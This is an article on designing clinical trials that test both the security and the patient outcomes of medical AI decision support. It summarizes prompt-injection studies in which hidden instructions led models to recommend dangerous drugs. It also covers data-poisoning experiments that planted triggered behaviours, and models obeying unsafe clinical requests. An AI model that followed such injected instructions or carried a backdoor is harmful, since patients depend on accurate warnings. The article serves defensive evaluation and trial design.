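# Clinical trials that test both the security and the clinical outcomes of medical AI decision support

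## What a combined trial is and why the evidence is usually separate

Medical AI decision support is software that advises a clinician about a particular patient. The advice can concern a diagnosis, test, drug or referral, and the clinician may accept or reject it. Two groups of researchers study this software, mostly separately. Clinical researchers run trials to find out whether patients do better when their clinicians have the advice. Security researchers attack the software, usually with no clinician or patient present, to find out whether they can make it fail.

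A combined trial tests both security and clinical outcomes in one study or a linked set of studies. Investigators subject a decision support system to specified attacks and measure the effects on the software, clinicians' decisions and, where they can do so safely, patients' health.

### Two examples and the parts of a trial

In traditional breast screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. A Swedish trial called MASAI tested software that also reads the images. According to Lund University, the software marked suspicious findings and gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it.

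*From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Sebin, 2026) describes an example from 16 primary-care clinics in Kenya that used a large language model, a system trained on a large amount of text to write replies to requests. The model produced recommendations about individual consultations, and some of these recommendations went into the patients' final documentation.

The MASAI trial illustrates why trials use randomization and a control group. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that 105,934 women were randomly assigned, in equal proportions, to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. If radiologists had chosen which women got the software, they might have chosen those with easier images, and nobody could have separated the effect of the software from the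 effect of that choice. The women assigned to standard reading were the control group, whose results estimate what would have happened without the software.

An endpoint is an outcome that investigators commit to measuring and analyzing when they write the trial's protocol, before the trial begins. This commitment stops them from searching the results for whichever outcome looks good. The primary endpoint in MASAI was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it.

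MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tested whether the new method was worse than the old one by more than a preset margin, here 20%. The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper limit is below 1.20, so the software passed. The confidence interval also contains 1.00, so the trial did not prove that the software reduces interval cancers. The same logic suits a security measure. Investigators comparing the original system with a defended version (the same system plus a specified security measure) would want to know whether the measure stops attacks and whether it worsens ordinary care by more than a stated margin.

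MASAI randomized women individually. A cluster-randomized trial instead assigns groups, such as all the patients of one clinician. Investigators choose this design when treating one patient can affect how the next is treated. For example, a clinician who learns something from the software still knows it when treating a control patient. Cluster trials need more patients, because patients of the same clinician tend to resemble one another, so each additional one adds less information than an unrelated patient would. The Kenyan work led to a cluster-randomized trial of 9,691 patients. Some attacks are another reason to randomize by cluster, because a person who shuts down a clinic's software, or corrupts a reference document it draws on, affects every patient there at once.

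### Accidental errors and deliberate attacks

An attack, unlike an accidental error, is a deliberate act meant to change, expose or disable the system. Both may produce wrong advice that looks identical on the clinician's screen, but they need different kinds of measurement.

Researchers can measure an error rate from ordinary use. According to Sebin and Sebin, reviewers in the Kenyan clinics found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 consultations, or 7.8%. If the consultations were independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 6.5% to 9.3%, and a similar clinic could use that range to forecast how many of its next thousand consultations would include a harmful recommendation.

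In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) used stored records to measure how often an algorithm recommended dangerous treatment for patients with sepsis, a severe infection with organ failure. The algorithm suggests doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure. The researchers defined four dangerous decisions, such as giving little or no treatment to a patient with very low blood pressure. The algorithm recommended one of the four at 20,079 of 984,269 decision points (2.0%). The clinicians who had treated these patients made such decisions at 2.2% of the points.

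Both figures are averages over the cases that happened to come up. Let p(x) be the share of cases of type x, and e(x) the probability that the software errs on that type. The ordinary error rate is the sum of p(x) · e(x) over all types. An attacker, however, picks the case, the moment and the method, and can discard every attempt that fails in rehearsal. If e(x, m) is the probability of an error on type x under method m, the relevant figure is its largest value over the types and methods available to the attacker. Suppose the software always fails on one type of case, which makes up one case in 10,000. That type adds only 0.01 percentage points to the ordinary error rate, but an attacker who can produce such cases at will can make the software fail every time.

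Regulators make a similar distinction. *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, guidance that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued on 3 February 2026, tells manufacturers to treat the exploitation of known weaknesses as a foreseeable way for a device to fail. FDA also wants to know how exploitable a weakness is and what harm to patients could follow. Cybermed's *Complete Guide to FDA Cybersecurity Risk Assessment*, a weaker source because it is a vendor's page, quotes FDA as saying that historical data cannot show how likely a security incident is. Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers errors and faults in its fourth paragraph and attempts to exploit vulnerabilities in its fifth, as *Resilient Artificial Intelligence in Health* (Sáez, Ferri and García-Gómez, 2024) points out.

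Reports of real incidents do not provide the missing frequency. Sebin and Sebin cite 266 reports on medical devices with machine learning, 16% of which described actual harm, but such reports do not include how often clinicians used the devices.

A combined trial can therefore estimate how much harm follows if a stated kind of attack takes place, but not how many patients attacks will harm in a year. The trial needs a threat model, which is a statement of who might attack, what access they have, what they want and which attacks the trial covers. The taxonomy from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, similarly classifies attacks on AI by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Readers can learn little from the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that produce the output the attacker wanted, unless they know what the attacker could do.

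### From a security failure to a patient

Security specialists commonly sort failures by whether they affect confidentiality, integrity or availability. FDA includes all three among its security objectives for medical devices. In a NIST presentation, Vassilev sorts attacks on AI models in nearly the same way, into those that compromise privacy, cause incorrect output or disrupt access. The attacks in the table come from *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a viewpoint article on language models in health systems. The last column gives one way each attack could hurt a patient.

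| Property | Meaning | Example of an attack | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Only authorized people can read the data | An instruction makes the model list every patient with HIV | A patient whose diagnosis leaks hides facts from the next clinician |
| Integrity | Nobody can alter data or advice without authority | An attacker makes a model with editing rights change a patient's record | A clinician relies on a false medication list and prescribes a dangerous combination |
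| Availability | Authorized users get the service when they need it | Repeated requests for an enormous report on one scan overload the system | An urgent scan waits and treatment starts late |

Delay is the best-documented of these harms outside AI. The FDA cites a 2020 ransomware attack (ransomware locks data until the victim pays) that forced a German hospital to send patients to another hospital. A leak is harder to detect with clinical measures because patients whose records an attacker has copied may recover as well as everyone else. A trial that recorded only deaths and complications would therefore miss the breach.

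Loss of integrity often affects patients through clinicians who believe the false advice and act on it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice without enough checking, makes this more likely. The Kenyan reviewers found 67 of the 115 harmful recommendations in final documentation. Those errors were accidental. An attacker might get more false advice accepted by choosing cases in which it looks plausible, or hours when staff have no time to check it.

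Telling clinicians to distrust the software does not solve the problem, because they would then also reject sound advice. Sebin and Sebin therefore define the aim as calibrated reliance under realistic workload. They add that a clinician's presence is a weak safeguard unless the clinician has the knowledge, time and authority to overrule the software.

### Three levels of evidence

Most studies of medical language models do not use real patient data. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) counted 4,609 studies published between January 2022 and September 2025. Of these, 1,704 used exam-style tasks, 1,857 used simulated scenarios, and 1,048 used real patient data. Only 19 of the studies with real patient data were prospective randomized trials.

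In tests of the model alone, researchers send inputs to the software and score its outputs. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, a security test, used simulated patient dialogues and no human participants. Prompt injection is text placed in a language model's input so that the model follows the attacker's instructions. These tests can show that a particular attack works on a particular version of the software, and how often, because the attack can be repeated thousands of times without risk to a patient. Researchers can also run the same attacks on a version with defenses added.

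They cannot establish whether a clinician would have noticed the output, believed it or acted on it. Good clinical scores do not prove that a model is secure either. Data poisoning means corrupting a model's training data so that the model later fails in a way the attacker chose, and Goh and colleagues note that poisoned models still achieve similar scores on standard medical benchmarks. Such scores also do not guarantee clinical value. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) notes that near-perfect results on licensing exams do not necessarily carry over to real settings. Tests on real records are closer to clinical practice but still limited. In the sepsis study, no one treated a patient on the algorithm's advice, so the records cannot show how patients would have responded if clinicians had followed it.

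In experiments with simulated patients, clinicians read cases, receive advice that the investigators have made right or wrong, and decide what to do. Because the investigators know the correct answer and control the advice, they can attribute a worse decision to the wrong advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarizes a randomized experiment in which flawed advice from ChatGPT worsened physicians' performance on six such cases.

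These experiments measure automation bias directly, but they leave out the pharmacist who queries the dose and the nurse who sees that the patient does not fit the diagnosis, and they produce no patient outcomes. Participants may also check less carefully than they would at work because they know nobody will be harmed, or more carefully because someone is watching. Such experiments can also fall outside regulatory definitions of a clinical trial. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*, which gave pharmacists good and bad advice, did not meet the US National Institutes of Health's definition.

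Only trials in working clinics show what happens to patients amid all the ordinary checks, delays and workarounds. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine* argues for randomized trials because retrospective and observational data cannot definitively establish clinical utility. Clinic studies can detect large effects. One US study of 6,848 patients with pneumonia, included in *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, reported an adjusted odds ratio of 0.62 for death within 30 days. However, many clinic studies do not report patient-level outcomes. Of the 11 studies in *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, five did.

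A clinic trial is limited as a test of security because it covers only the conditions that occurred while it ran. If nobody attacked the system, a good result shows only that the software is safe or useful when nobody attacks it. The Kenyan trial found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days, which is evidence about ordinary use but not about the effect of an attack.

Security and clinical evidence are usually separate partly because they require different methods. Security testers look for the worst case by changing their inputs until the system fails, and their tests improve the more they adapt. Clinical investigators want to know the average effect in ordinary patients, which requires a fixed protocol and a stable intervention. They also must not knowingly introduce dangerous advice into a patient's care. A linked set of studies can meet both sets of requirements.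 Investigators would first find the attacks that work on the model alone, then show the resulting advice to clinicians treating simulated patients, and test in a working clinic only what they can test there safely.

### The search for an existing combined trial

Reviews suggest that clinical evaluations have rarely assessed security. In August 2026, Matsuoka, Takahashi and colleagues reported in *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* that none of the 247 studies they reviewed assessed security and two assessed privacy. They searched the literature on 15 January 2025, so the count omits later work such as the prompt-injection study above.

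A search on 4 December 2026 found no trial with real patients that had both a security endpoint and a patient outcome. The search was brief, consisting of two queries of open-access biomedical papers published since January 2025 and one web query for records from ClinicalTrials.gov, the US trial registry. It did not query any registry directly, and it could have missed papers in subscription journals, unpublished trials and trials that describe their security testing in other words. The result suggests that combined trials are rare but does not prove that none exists.

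The closest studies we found each had part of the combined design. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* describes a language model used in a live hospital record system and a framework for its security and governance. In a one-month pilot with 28 physicians, 64% used the system daily, and 1,028 people later used it across the hospital. The study measured adoption and explicitly excluded clinical outcomes.

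The registered trial *Prospective Evaluation of a Point-of-Care Artificial Intelligence Model in Critical Care Outcomes* covers the clinical side. The plan is to enroll 1,000 adults and test advice from ChatGPT-5 in critical care. Recruitment had not begun when a copy of the trial's record appeared in May 2026. The record lists the advice as the intervention and does not mention an attack. Investigators should search ClinicalTrials.gov and other countries' registries directly before calling their own combined trial the first.

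## Choosing the attacks and stating the trial's question

No trial can cover every attack on a decision support system. Investigators have to choose a few attacks, explain how each could hurt a patient, and decide which groups the trial will compare.

A hypothetical primary care tool reads the clinician's notes and any documents the practice receives from outside, and flags possible treatment errors, such as a new drug that interacts dangerously with one the patient already takes. Suppose someone hides instructions in a referral letter sent to the practice. The letter looks ordinary to the clinician, but the tool's language model also reads the hidden text. If the attack works, the model follows those instructions and gives no warning about a dangerous prescription.

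### Writing the threat model

A threat model for this trial has six parts. Investigators should write them in the order shown in the table, because each part limits the ones below it. For example, an attacker who can only send letters cannot retrain the model.

| Part | Referral-letter example |
|---|---|
| What the trial protects | The tool's warnings about dangerous prescriptions, and the patients who depend on them |
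| Who attacks | An outsider who can get a letter into the practice's incoming documents |
| What access the attacker has | Can send letters and rehearse on a similar tool; cannot log in to the practice's system or change the model |
| Route | Text in the letter that the tool reads and the clinician does not see |
| Clinical aim | No warning appears when a clinician prescribes a drug that could seriously harm this patient |
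| What the trial leaves out | Theft of records, shutdown of the tool, corrupted training data, attacks by staff |

The attacker's access largely determines how far the trial's results apply. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) gives a threat model for a very different attacker, a hospital employee who corrupts training data. Radiology technicians and research coordinators, for instance, can add false samples during their normal work and may know roughly what type of model the hospital uses, but they cannot change the model's code or the system in use. A filter that removes hidden text from incoming letters would not stop such an employee.

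Some alarming laboratory results depend on far more access than a letter writer has. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, researchers planted false biomedical facts in a model by changing 1.1% of its weights, the numbers it learns in training. They checked the method on 1,025 such facts, and the model kept its performance on other biomedical tasks. This attack requires control of a copy of the model. The result is a good reason to check where a hospital's model came from, but it does not show what a hidden instruction in a letter can do.

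When investigators define the attack route, they have to specify which parts of a document the tool reads. According to *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, attackers can also hide instructions in images and in a file's metadata, the descriptive data stored with it. If the practice's software passes only plain text to the model, investigators can leave out those routes and report the omission.

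The attack's clinical aim should be specific enough to determine which cases the trial needs. An attacker who wants to suppress warnings can succeed only when the clinician is about to make a real error, so every case used to test that attack must contain one. If the attacker instead wants to trigger false warnings, perhaps to make clinicians stop a useful drug, the trial needs cases in which the prescription is correct. A success rate pooled across both attacks would not describe either one.

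An attack that a trial leaves out may still be common or harmful. Investigators should give a reason for each exclusion so that nobody later cites, for example, a trial that covered only hidden text as evidence about theft of records.

A published threat model can describe the route and intended effect of an attack without including a usable example. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* includes only redacted examples and makes their full text available to journal editors and qualified reviewers on request.

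### Evidence on hidden instructions

That study is also the most detailed source here on how often prompt injection changes medical advice. Its main result is an attack success rate of 94.4%. The investigators wrote 12 clinical scenarios and ran each one three times with an attack and three times without on each of three small commercial models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.0-flash-lite and Claude-3-haiku. This produced 108 attacked dialogues and 108 controls. In each six-turn dialogue, a simulated patient talked with the model. In the attacked dialogues, a program altered the patient's message at the third turn. The investigators scored the model's recommendation at the fourth.

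The attack produced unsafe advice in 102 of 108 dialogues. The controls produced it in 4 of 108 (3.7%), although another passage in the paper reports only one such control. All six failed attacks involved Claude-3-haiku, which refused in all three runs to recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient.

These 108 dialogues repeat 12 scenarios, so they provide less information than 108 unrelated cases would. The study is strong evidence that the attack worked on these models in these scenarios, but weaker evidence of how often it would work across the problems seen in primary care.

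The paper also appears to have swapped the labels on its results for the two highest levels of harm. It reports success in 33 of 36 dialogues (91.7%) at the highest level and 42 of 45 at the level below. But its list of scenarios puts five at the highest level, which makes 45 dialogues, and four at the next, which makes 36. If the labels were swapped, the rate for the most dangerous scenarios is 93.3%, which hardly changes the conclusion.

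In October 2025 the investigators tried a refined attack on three flagship models. It succeeded in five of five runs on GPT-5, five of five on Gemini 2.5 Pro and four of five on Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and none of the controls gave unsafe advice. This is the source of the claim that flagship models fail 80% to 100% of the time. But all 15 attacked runs used the same thalidomide scenario. Even if the runs were independent, five successes in five would be compatible with a true rate as low as 48%, and four in five with a rate from about 28% to more than 99%. The test shows that the flagship models of 2025 were vulnerable to this attack, but its results cannot be used to rank them and do not apply directly to models released in 2026.

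This study differs from the referral-letter example in several ways. The flagship test simulated malicious code in the patient's web browser that changed the message before it reached the model, whereas the letter writer controls only a document. The simulated users were patients with no clinician present. The attacker also tried to make the model recommend a dangerous drug, which may be easier or harder than making it omit a warning. The paper mentions documents and health records as possible routes, but the study did not test them. Investigators would therefore have to measure the letter's success rate themselves, on the exact version of the tool that will enter the trial.

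By the sixth turn, the models still gave the manipulated recommendation in 75 of the 108 attacked dialogues (69.4%). Hidden text in a letter stays in the patient's record, so a tool that rereads old letters at each visit could process it many times. A test that stops after one consultation might therefore miss part of the effect.

### False statements and realistic cases

A false clinical statement in plain view, such as a claim that the patient has no allergies, could have the same effect as a hidden instruction if the tool relies on it. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a study in which researchers added one fabricated recommendation to each of a set of real hospital discharge summaries. One recommendation was for patients with bleeding from an inflamed esophagus to drink cold milk, and several models accepted it. The announcement gives no rates and mentions nine models, while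 Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) mentions 20. Reuters adds that the models accepted errors in discharge notes more often than errors in social media conversations. This is a concern for any tool that reads letters from other clinics, since these look like discharge notes.

Earlier work from the same hospital had similar findings. *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models would elaborate on fabricated details in prompts. According to The Independent's *AI chatbots ‘highly vulnerable’ to repeating false medical information, experts warn*, each patient scenario contained one invented disease, symptom or test, and the models often explained it with confidence.

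A trial could include both hidden instructions and visible false statements, but it should count them as separate attacks, since removing hidden text may stop hidden instructions but cannot stop visible false statements. A false statement can also mislead the clinician directly, and it can get into a letter by accident.

Whichever attack they choose, investigators will have to show that their cases are realistic. Chang, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, reviewed 33 studies that tested whether medical language models cope with difficult or misleading input. They judged 11 of the studies (33%) clinically plausible, 19 implausible and three mixed. These figures do not show that most attacks in this literature are unrealistic, because the reviewers asked whether a practicing clinician might plausibly pose the question,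 and they counted deliberate deception as implausible. Deception was the reason in 15 of the 19 cases. A hidden instruction in a referral letter would fail the same rule, even though an attacker might send exactly that.

Three other studies failed because they used input that would not occur in any clinical process, such as text with a placeholder in place of the medical terms. That criticism does apply to security tests. An attack is realistic if the attacker in the threat model could deliver it by the stated route and everything else in the case looks like ordinary care. Clinicians should check the second condition, and reading the finished cases is not enough. Of the 19 reviewed studies that involved experts, only eight had plausible designs.

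### Data poisoning

Poisoning attacks are harder to include in a trial, and the evidence for them varies in quality. Abtahi and colleagues combine laboratory findings with their own scenarios, and investigators should use the two for different purposes.

The laboratory findings come from 41 security studies published between 2019 and 2025. In the experiments the analysis tabulates, researchers planted a hidden behavior with 100 to 500 poisoned samples. A trigger, a pattern chosen by the attacker, set off that behavior in 60% to 95% of the inputs that contained it. The number of poisoned samples mattered more than their share of the data. Image models needed roughly 200 to 400 whether the training set had 10,000 images or a million. Abtahi and colleagues attribute this to repetition. Training typically passes over the data three to five times, so the model processes 250 poisoned samples a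 total of 750 to 1,250 times, regardless of the number of clean samples.

Most of these experiments used general photo collections, standard language datasets or simulations, and only some used medical images. They make it credible that a few hundred samples could corrupt a clinical model, but they do not show how often an attack would succeed against any particular tool in a hospital. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025) summarizes a more direct medical test, in which researchers implanted false medical information in a popular training dataset. Even a small amount could result in harmful models.

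The second half of the analysis describes eight hypothetical attacks. In one, a group recruits 200 to 500 people to visit clinics over 12 to 18 months and recite scripted symptoms, so that the false records later corrupt any model trained on them. Abtahi and colleagues know of no precedent for this. They rate their confidence as medium for five of the eight scenarios and low for the other three. They relied on expert judgment to estimate that hospitals would need six months to several years to notice such attacks. The scenarios can help investigators think of attack routes they had overlooked, but they are not evidence of how often poisoning occurs or how many patients it harms.

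Another reason the referral-letter trial leaves out poisoning is practical. Investigators can't turn poisoning on for one letter and off for the next, as they can with hidden text. Once poisoned, a model may malfunction whenever a patient's record happens to contain the trigger. A study of poisoning would need two copies of the model, one clean and one poisoned, kept away from patient care while experts compare their advice.

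### Attackers who adapt

Investigators could write 50 altered letters in advance and use them on every version of the tool. A fixed list makes the test easy to repeat and the versions easy to compare. But it understates the danger, because a real attacker whose first letter fails can rewrite it and try again.

Suppose that each new letter has a 2% chance of working and that attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of *k* letters works is then 1 − 0.98^*k*, which is 64% for 50 letters and 98% for 200. A tester who averaged over all letters would report a success rate of 2%, but an attacker with time to try 200 letters would almost certainly find one that works. Real attempts are not independent. An attacker who learns from each failure may need far fewer than 200 letters, while a defense that blocks this route entirely would stop them all.

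Another weakness of fixed lists is that developers can prepare for them. Once they know the 50 letters, they can adjust the tool to reject those letters without fixing the underlying fault.

Direct comparisons of fixed and adaptive attacks on clinical tools would show how large the gap is, but the available medical evidence is indirect. Claude-3-haiku resisted the original thalidomide attack, while the newer Claude 4.5 Sonnet usually failed against a refined version. The investigators took this as a sign that attacks can improve faster than defenses. Both the model and the attack had changed, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the refinement.

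*SycoEval-EM* (2026) used simulated patients who pressed emergency-care models for unnecessary scans and drugs over several turns of conversation. Across 20 models and 1,875 encounters, individual models gave in between 0% and 100% of the time. Requests for scans succeeded more often (38.8%) than requests for opioids (25.0%). A model's general capability was a poor guide to its resistance, which gives investigators a reason not to assume that a more capable model is safer. *SycoEval-EM* concludes that static benchmarks do not adequately predict safety under social pressure. This supports adaptive testing, but the study does not measure how much a fixed list of attacks would miss, because persuading a model in conversation is different from searching for text that defeats it.

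Adaptive testing can make the comparison between versions unfair. If one team spends a week attacking the original tool and another spends an afternoon on the defended version, the defended version will look better whether or not the defense works. The protocol can largely prevent this by setting an attack budget, which specifies the number of testers, their skills, their knowledge of the tool, their working hours and the number of attempts they may make. For the referral-letter tool, the investigators might allow two experienced testers 40 hours and 2,000 attempts against each version. A pilot study would have to show whether these illustrative numbers are sensible.

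Testers should attack each version separately. If the investigators reused only the letters that had worked against the original tool, the defended version would have an unfair advantage, because nobody would have adapted those letters to it. Testers also learn as they go, so the order of the attacks matters. Two teams of similar skill could start with different versions and then swap.

When the time runs out, the investigators make no further changes to the letters they use with clinicians, because the clinical part of the trial needs a fixed protocol.

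A 40-hour budget cannot prove that a tool is secure, because real attackers do not stop then, and a defense might only delay their success until hour 41. Investigators can reduce this problem by reporting when each successful attack occurred, so that readers can see whether successes were still accumulating at the end. The trial can then support the limited claim that one version resisted attacks better than the other under equal and stated effort. This is enough to compare the two versions, though a hospital deciding whether to buy the tool would want to know more.

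### Four questions and the groups they need

"Is the tool safe under attack?" is too vague for a trial because it combines four questions that need different comparisons. The harmful-decision rates in the table are invented. Each rate is the share of clinical decisions that independent experts judge likely to harm the patient.

| Question | Groups to compare | Result in the invented example |
|---|---|---|
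| Does the tool help when nobody attacks? | Original tool without attack (6%) and no tool (10%) | The tool prevents 4 harmful decisions per 100 |
| How much harm does an attack add? | Original tool with attack (14%) and without attack (6%) | The attack adds 8 per 100 |
| Is the attacked tool worse than no tool? | Original tool with attack (14%) and no tool (10%) | The attacked tool causes 4 more per 100 |
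| Does a defended version reduce harm without losing benefit? | With attack: defended version (8%) and original (14%). Without attack: defended version (7%) and original (6%) | The defense prevents 6 per 100 under attack and adds 1 per 100 otherwise |

Four of these groups form a two-by-two design, in which the investigators independently vary whether the tool has the defense and whether the case contains an attack. The design can measure the harm an attack adds and the effects of the defense, and test whether the attack does less harm when the tool has the defense. In the example, the attack adds 8 harmful decisions per 100 with the original tool and only 1 per 100 with the defended version, so the defense prevents 7 of the 8.

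Every group in a two-by-two design has the tool, so the trial cannot show whether a clinic should use it at all. Answering that requires a fifth group whose clinicians work without the tool. This group is worth adding to any trial that claims to show whether an attacked tool is worse than none, even when investigators already have good evidence of the tool's ordinary benefit, because a figure taken from an earlier trial would come from different clinicians and cases.

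The harm that a defense causes in ordinary use deserves as much attention as the harm it prevents. Let *g* be the number of harmful decisions per 100 that the defense prevents in attacked cases, and *c* the number per 100 that it adds in ordinary ones. The defense reduces total harm only if the share of cases under attack exceeds *c*/(*c* + *g*), a threshold that a clinic can calculate from a trial's estimates of *g* and *c*. With *g* = 6 and *c* = 1, the threshold is one case in seven. Few if any practices are likely to receive malicious letters at that rate. If the defense added only 0.1 harmful decisions per 100, the threshold would fall to 1.6%. The formula treats all harmful decisions as equally serious, so a defense against rare but lethal errors could still be worthwhile below the threshold.

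The unattacked groups should receive the same letter without the hidden text. Otherwise the investigators might blame the attack for errors that the tool makes anyway. The opioid scenarios in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* illustrate this risk. At the sixth turn, the models gave the unsafe recommendation in 18 of 36 attacked dialogues, but 10 of 36 control dialogues also contained mildly inappropriate opioid advice.

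A visible false statement in a letter, such as a false claim about allergies, may also deceive clinicians who don't have the tool. To isolate the tool's contribution, the investigators would have to give the same false letter to some clinicians with the tool and to others without it. Hidden text doesn't require this extra comparison, because clinicians without the tool never see the text.

The defended version could include a written reminder in the model's instructions, which is easy to add. In *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2026) asked 20 models to choose among two safe and two unsafe actions after a request to do something unsafe. Some runs included a short reminder to verify or escalate if a choice conflicted with policy or patient safety. Harmful choices fell from 16.6% to 10.1% with the reminder. Market Business News, reporting on the version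 published in *Communications Medicine* in September 2026, says that 19 of the 20 models improved.

The average combines results from 501 synthetic cases and 100 cases based on recommendations from real discharge notes, so it mostly reflects the synthetic ones. The reminder lowered the harmful share from 10.6% to 7.2% in the synthetic cases and from 46.6% to 24.5% in those based on real notes. A tool that reads referral letters probably has more in common with the cases based on real notes, where the reminder helped more but the harmful share also remained higher.

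The models did not always respond to the same case in the same way. According to Market Business News, all ten responses fell into one category in 80.4% of the groups of ten identical runs, and some of the other groups included both safe and harmful choices. Investigators should therefore run each altered letter many times before deciding that a version resists it.

The study tested open requests rather than hidden ones. In one example, the model was told not to arrange blood tests that a doctor had recommended the day before. Adding social pressure, such as an order from a superior, made little difference. Without a reminder, models chose harmful actions in 14.3% of runs with no pressure and 16.0% of runs with pressure from authority. The overall rate of 16.6% does not quite fit these figures, because it is higher than the rate for any single condition. It remains to be tested whether a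 reminder would stop a model from following text that the clinician cannot see.

The reminder study also leaves half of the fourth question open. Every case contained an unsafe request, so a model that escalated everything would have scored perfectly. In primary care, clinicians would soon ignore a tool that flagged every prescription. The groups without an attack must therefore include many correct prescriptions, and ordinary letters with odd formatting or leftover text, so that the trial can measure how often the defended version raises false alarms.

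## Choosing outcomes that connect an attack to patient harm

An attack on a decision support system harms a patient only if several things happen in turn. In the referral-letter example, suppose the patient takes methotrexate for arthritis and visits the practice with a urinary infection. The clinician chooses trimethoprim, an antibiotic that can cause bone marrow failure in people who take methotrexate. The tool should warn about the combination, but the letter contains a hidden instruction not to.

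For an attack to harm a patient, someone has to attempt it, the tool's output has to change, the change has to go undetected, the clinician has to act on the output, and that decision has to injure the patient. Investigators who measure only whether the output changed will not know whether anyone was in danger. If they count only injured patients, they will not know why an attack failed to hurt anyone or whether the next one would.

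### The chain and its formula

The expected harm from one attempted attack is the product of four terms:

*Expected harm = P(output changes | attack attempted) × P(change goes undetected | output changed) × P(clinician acts | change undetected) × E(harm | clinician acted)*

P(X | Y) is the probability of X given that Y happened, and E(harm | clinician acted) is the average harm given that the clinician acted. Each term is also conditional on all the earlier events. If investigators define harm as death or serious injury, the product is the probability that one attempted attack ends in either.

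Investigators must define two of these events carefully. When the attack removes a warning, "the clinician acts" means going ahead with the prescription. Detection stops the chain only if it happens before that decision. If a pharmacist queries the trimethoprim an hour later and the patient never takes it, the clinician still made a harmful decision, and the pharmacist's check lowers the last term.

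The product also includes harm that would have happened without the attack, because some clinicians override correct warnings. Subtracting the harm in the unattacked groups leaves the harm the attack adds.

A defense can target any of the terms, but changing one may change another. A filter that halves the first term halves expected harm only if clinicians keep checking as carefully as before. If they check less carefully because the practice has a filter, the second term rises and offsets part of the reduction.

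The chain describes attacks that alter the tool's advice. In a shutdown the tool gives no advice, staff notice quickly, and patients suffer mainly from delay and missing information. Stolen records can hurt patients without any clinician making a decision. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a Finnish case in which a hacker blackmailed psychotherapy patients with their therapy notes, and the blackmail contributed to one patient's suicide. A trial that covered theft would need to measure distress and avoidance of care.

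Averages are especially misleading here because the same patients can be at higher risk at several steps between the attack and harm. Suppose that an attack has changed the output unnoticed, and that one patient in ten takes many drugs. Clinicians act on the false output for 60% of these patients, and 30% of those then suffer serious harm. For everyone else, the figures are 20% and 1%.

Averaged over all patients, the two probabilities are 24% and 3.9%. Investigators who took these averages from separate studies and multiplied them would predict serious harm in 0.9% of patients. The correct figure is 2.0%, because the patients whose clinicians are most easily misled are also the easiest to harm. An attacker who targeted only patients who take many drugs would seriously harm 18% of them. Investigators should therefore measure as many links as possible in the same cases and report results separately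 for high-risk groups named in the protocol.

### Measuring each link

The table defines the measures for the referral-letter trial. Some describe the tool's resilience, which is its ability to resist an attack, detect it, limit its clinical effect and return to normal service.

| Measure | Denominator or time span | Who judges | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | All altered letters given to the tool | Testers, using a written rule such as "no warning before the clinician signs" | Add clumsy letters that were never likely to work |
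| Detection rate | Altered letters that changed the output | Investigators, who match alarms and staff reports to a secret list | Count clumsy letters that would have failed anyway |
| False-alarm rate | All ordinary letters | Investigators, using the same list | Test only short, tidy letters |
| Time to detection | From the letter's arrival to the first correct alarm or report | Investigators, using computer logs and dated reports | Leave out attacks that nobody noticed |
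| Time to recovery | From detection to normal service | An independent tester, using cases chosen in advance | Declare recovery as soon as the tool restarts |
| Harmful-decision rate | All clinical decisions in the group | Independent experts who do not know which group a decision came from | Add cases in which no choice could hurt the patient |
| Severity of harm | All clinical decisions, counted separately at each level | The same experts, using a published scale | Merge severe harm with mild harm |
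| Patient outcome | All patients assigned to the group | Assessors who do not know the group | Stop follow-up before the harm appears |

A filter's detection rate can be misleading if it counts attacks that had no effect on the tool. Suppose testers submit 100 altered letters, and 40 of them suppress the warning. If a filter flags 50 letters, all from the other 60, it has detected half of the altered letters but none of those that suppressed the warning. The formula should therefore use the detection rate among attacks that changed the output. To identify those attacks, investigators should run the letters through the tool with the filter switched off.

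Investigators should also report how many prescriptions the tool checked under the attacker's influence before anyone noticed the attack. A ten-day delay in detection may not matter if the patient gets no new prescriptions in that time, but it matters a great deal if the patient gets four. If nobody has noticed an attack when the trial ends, the analysis should record its detection time as longer than the period observed, because leaving out such attacks would make a monitoring system that misses many of them look fast.

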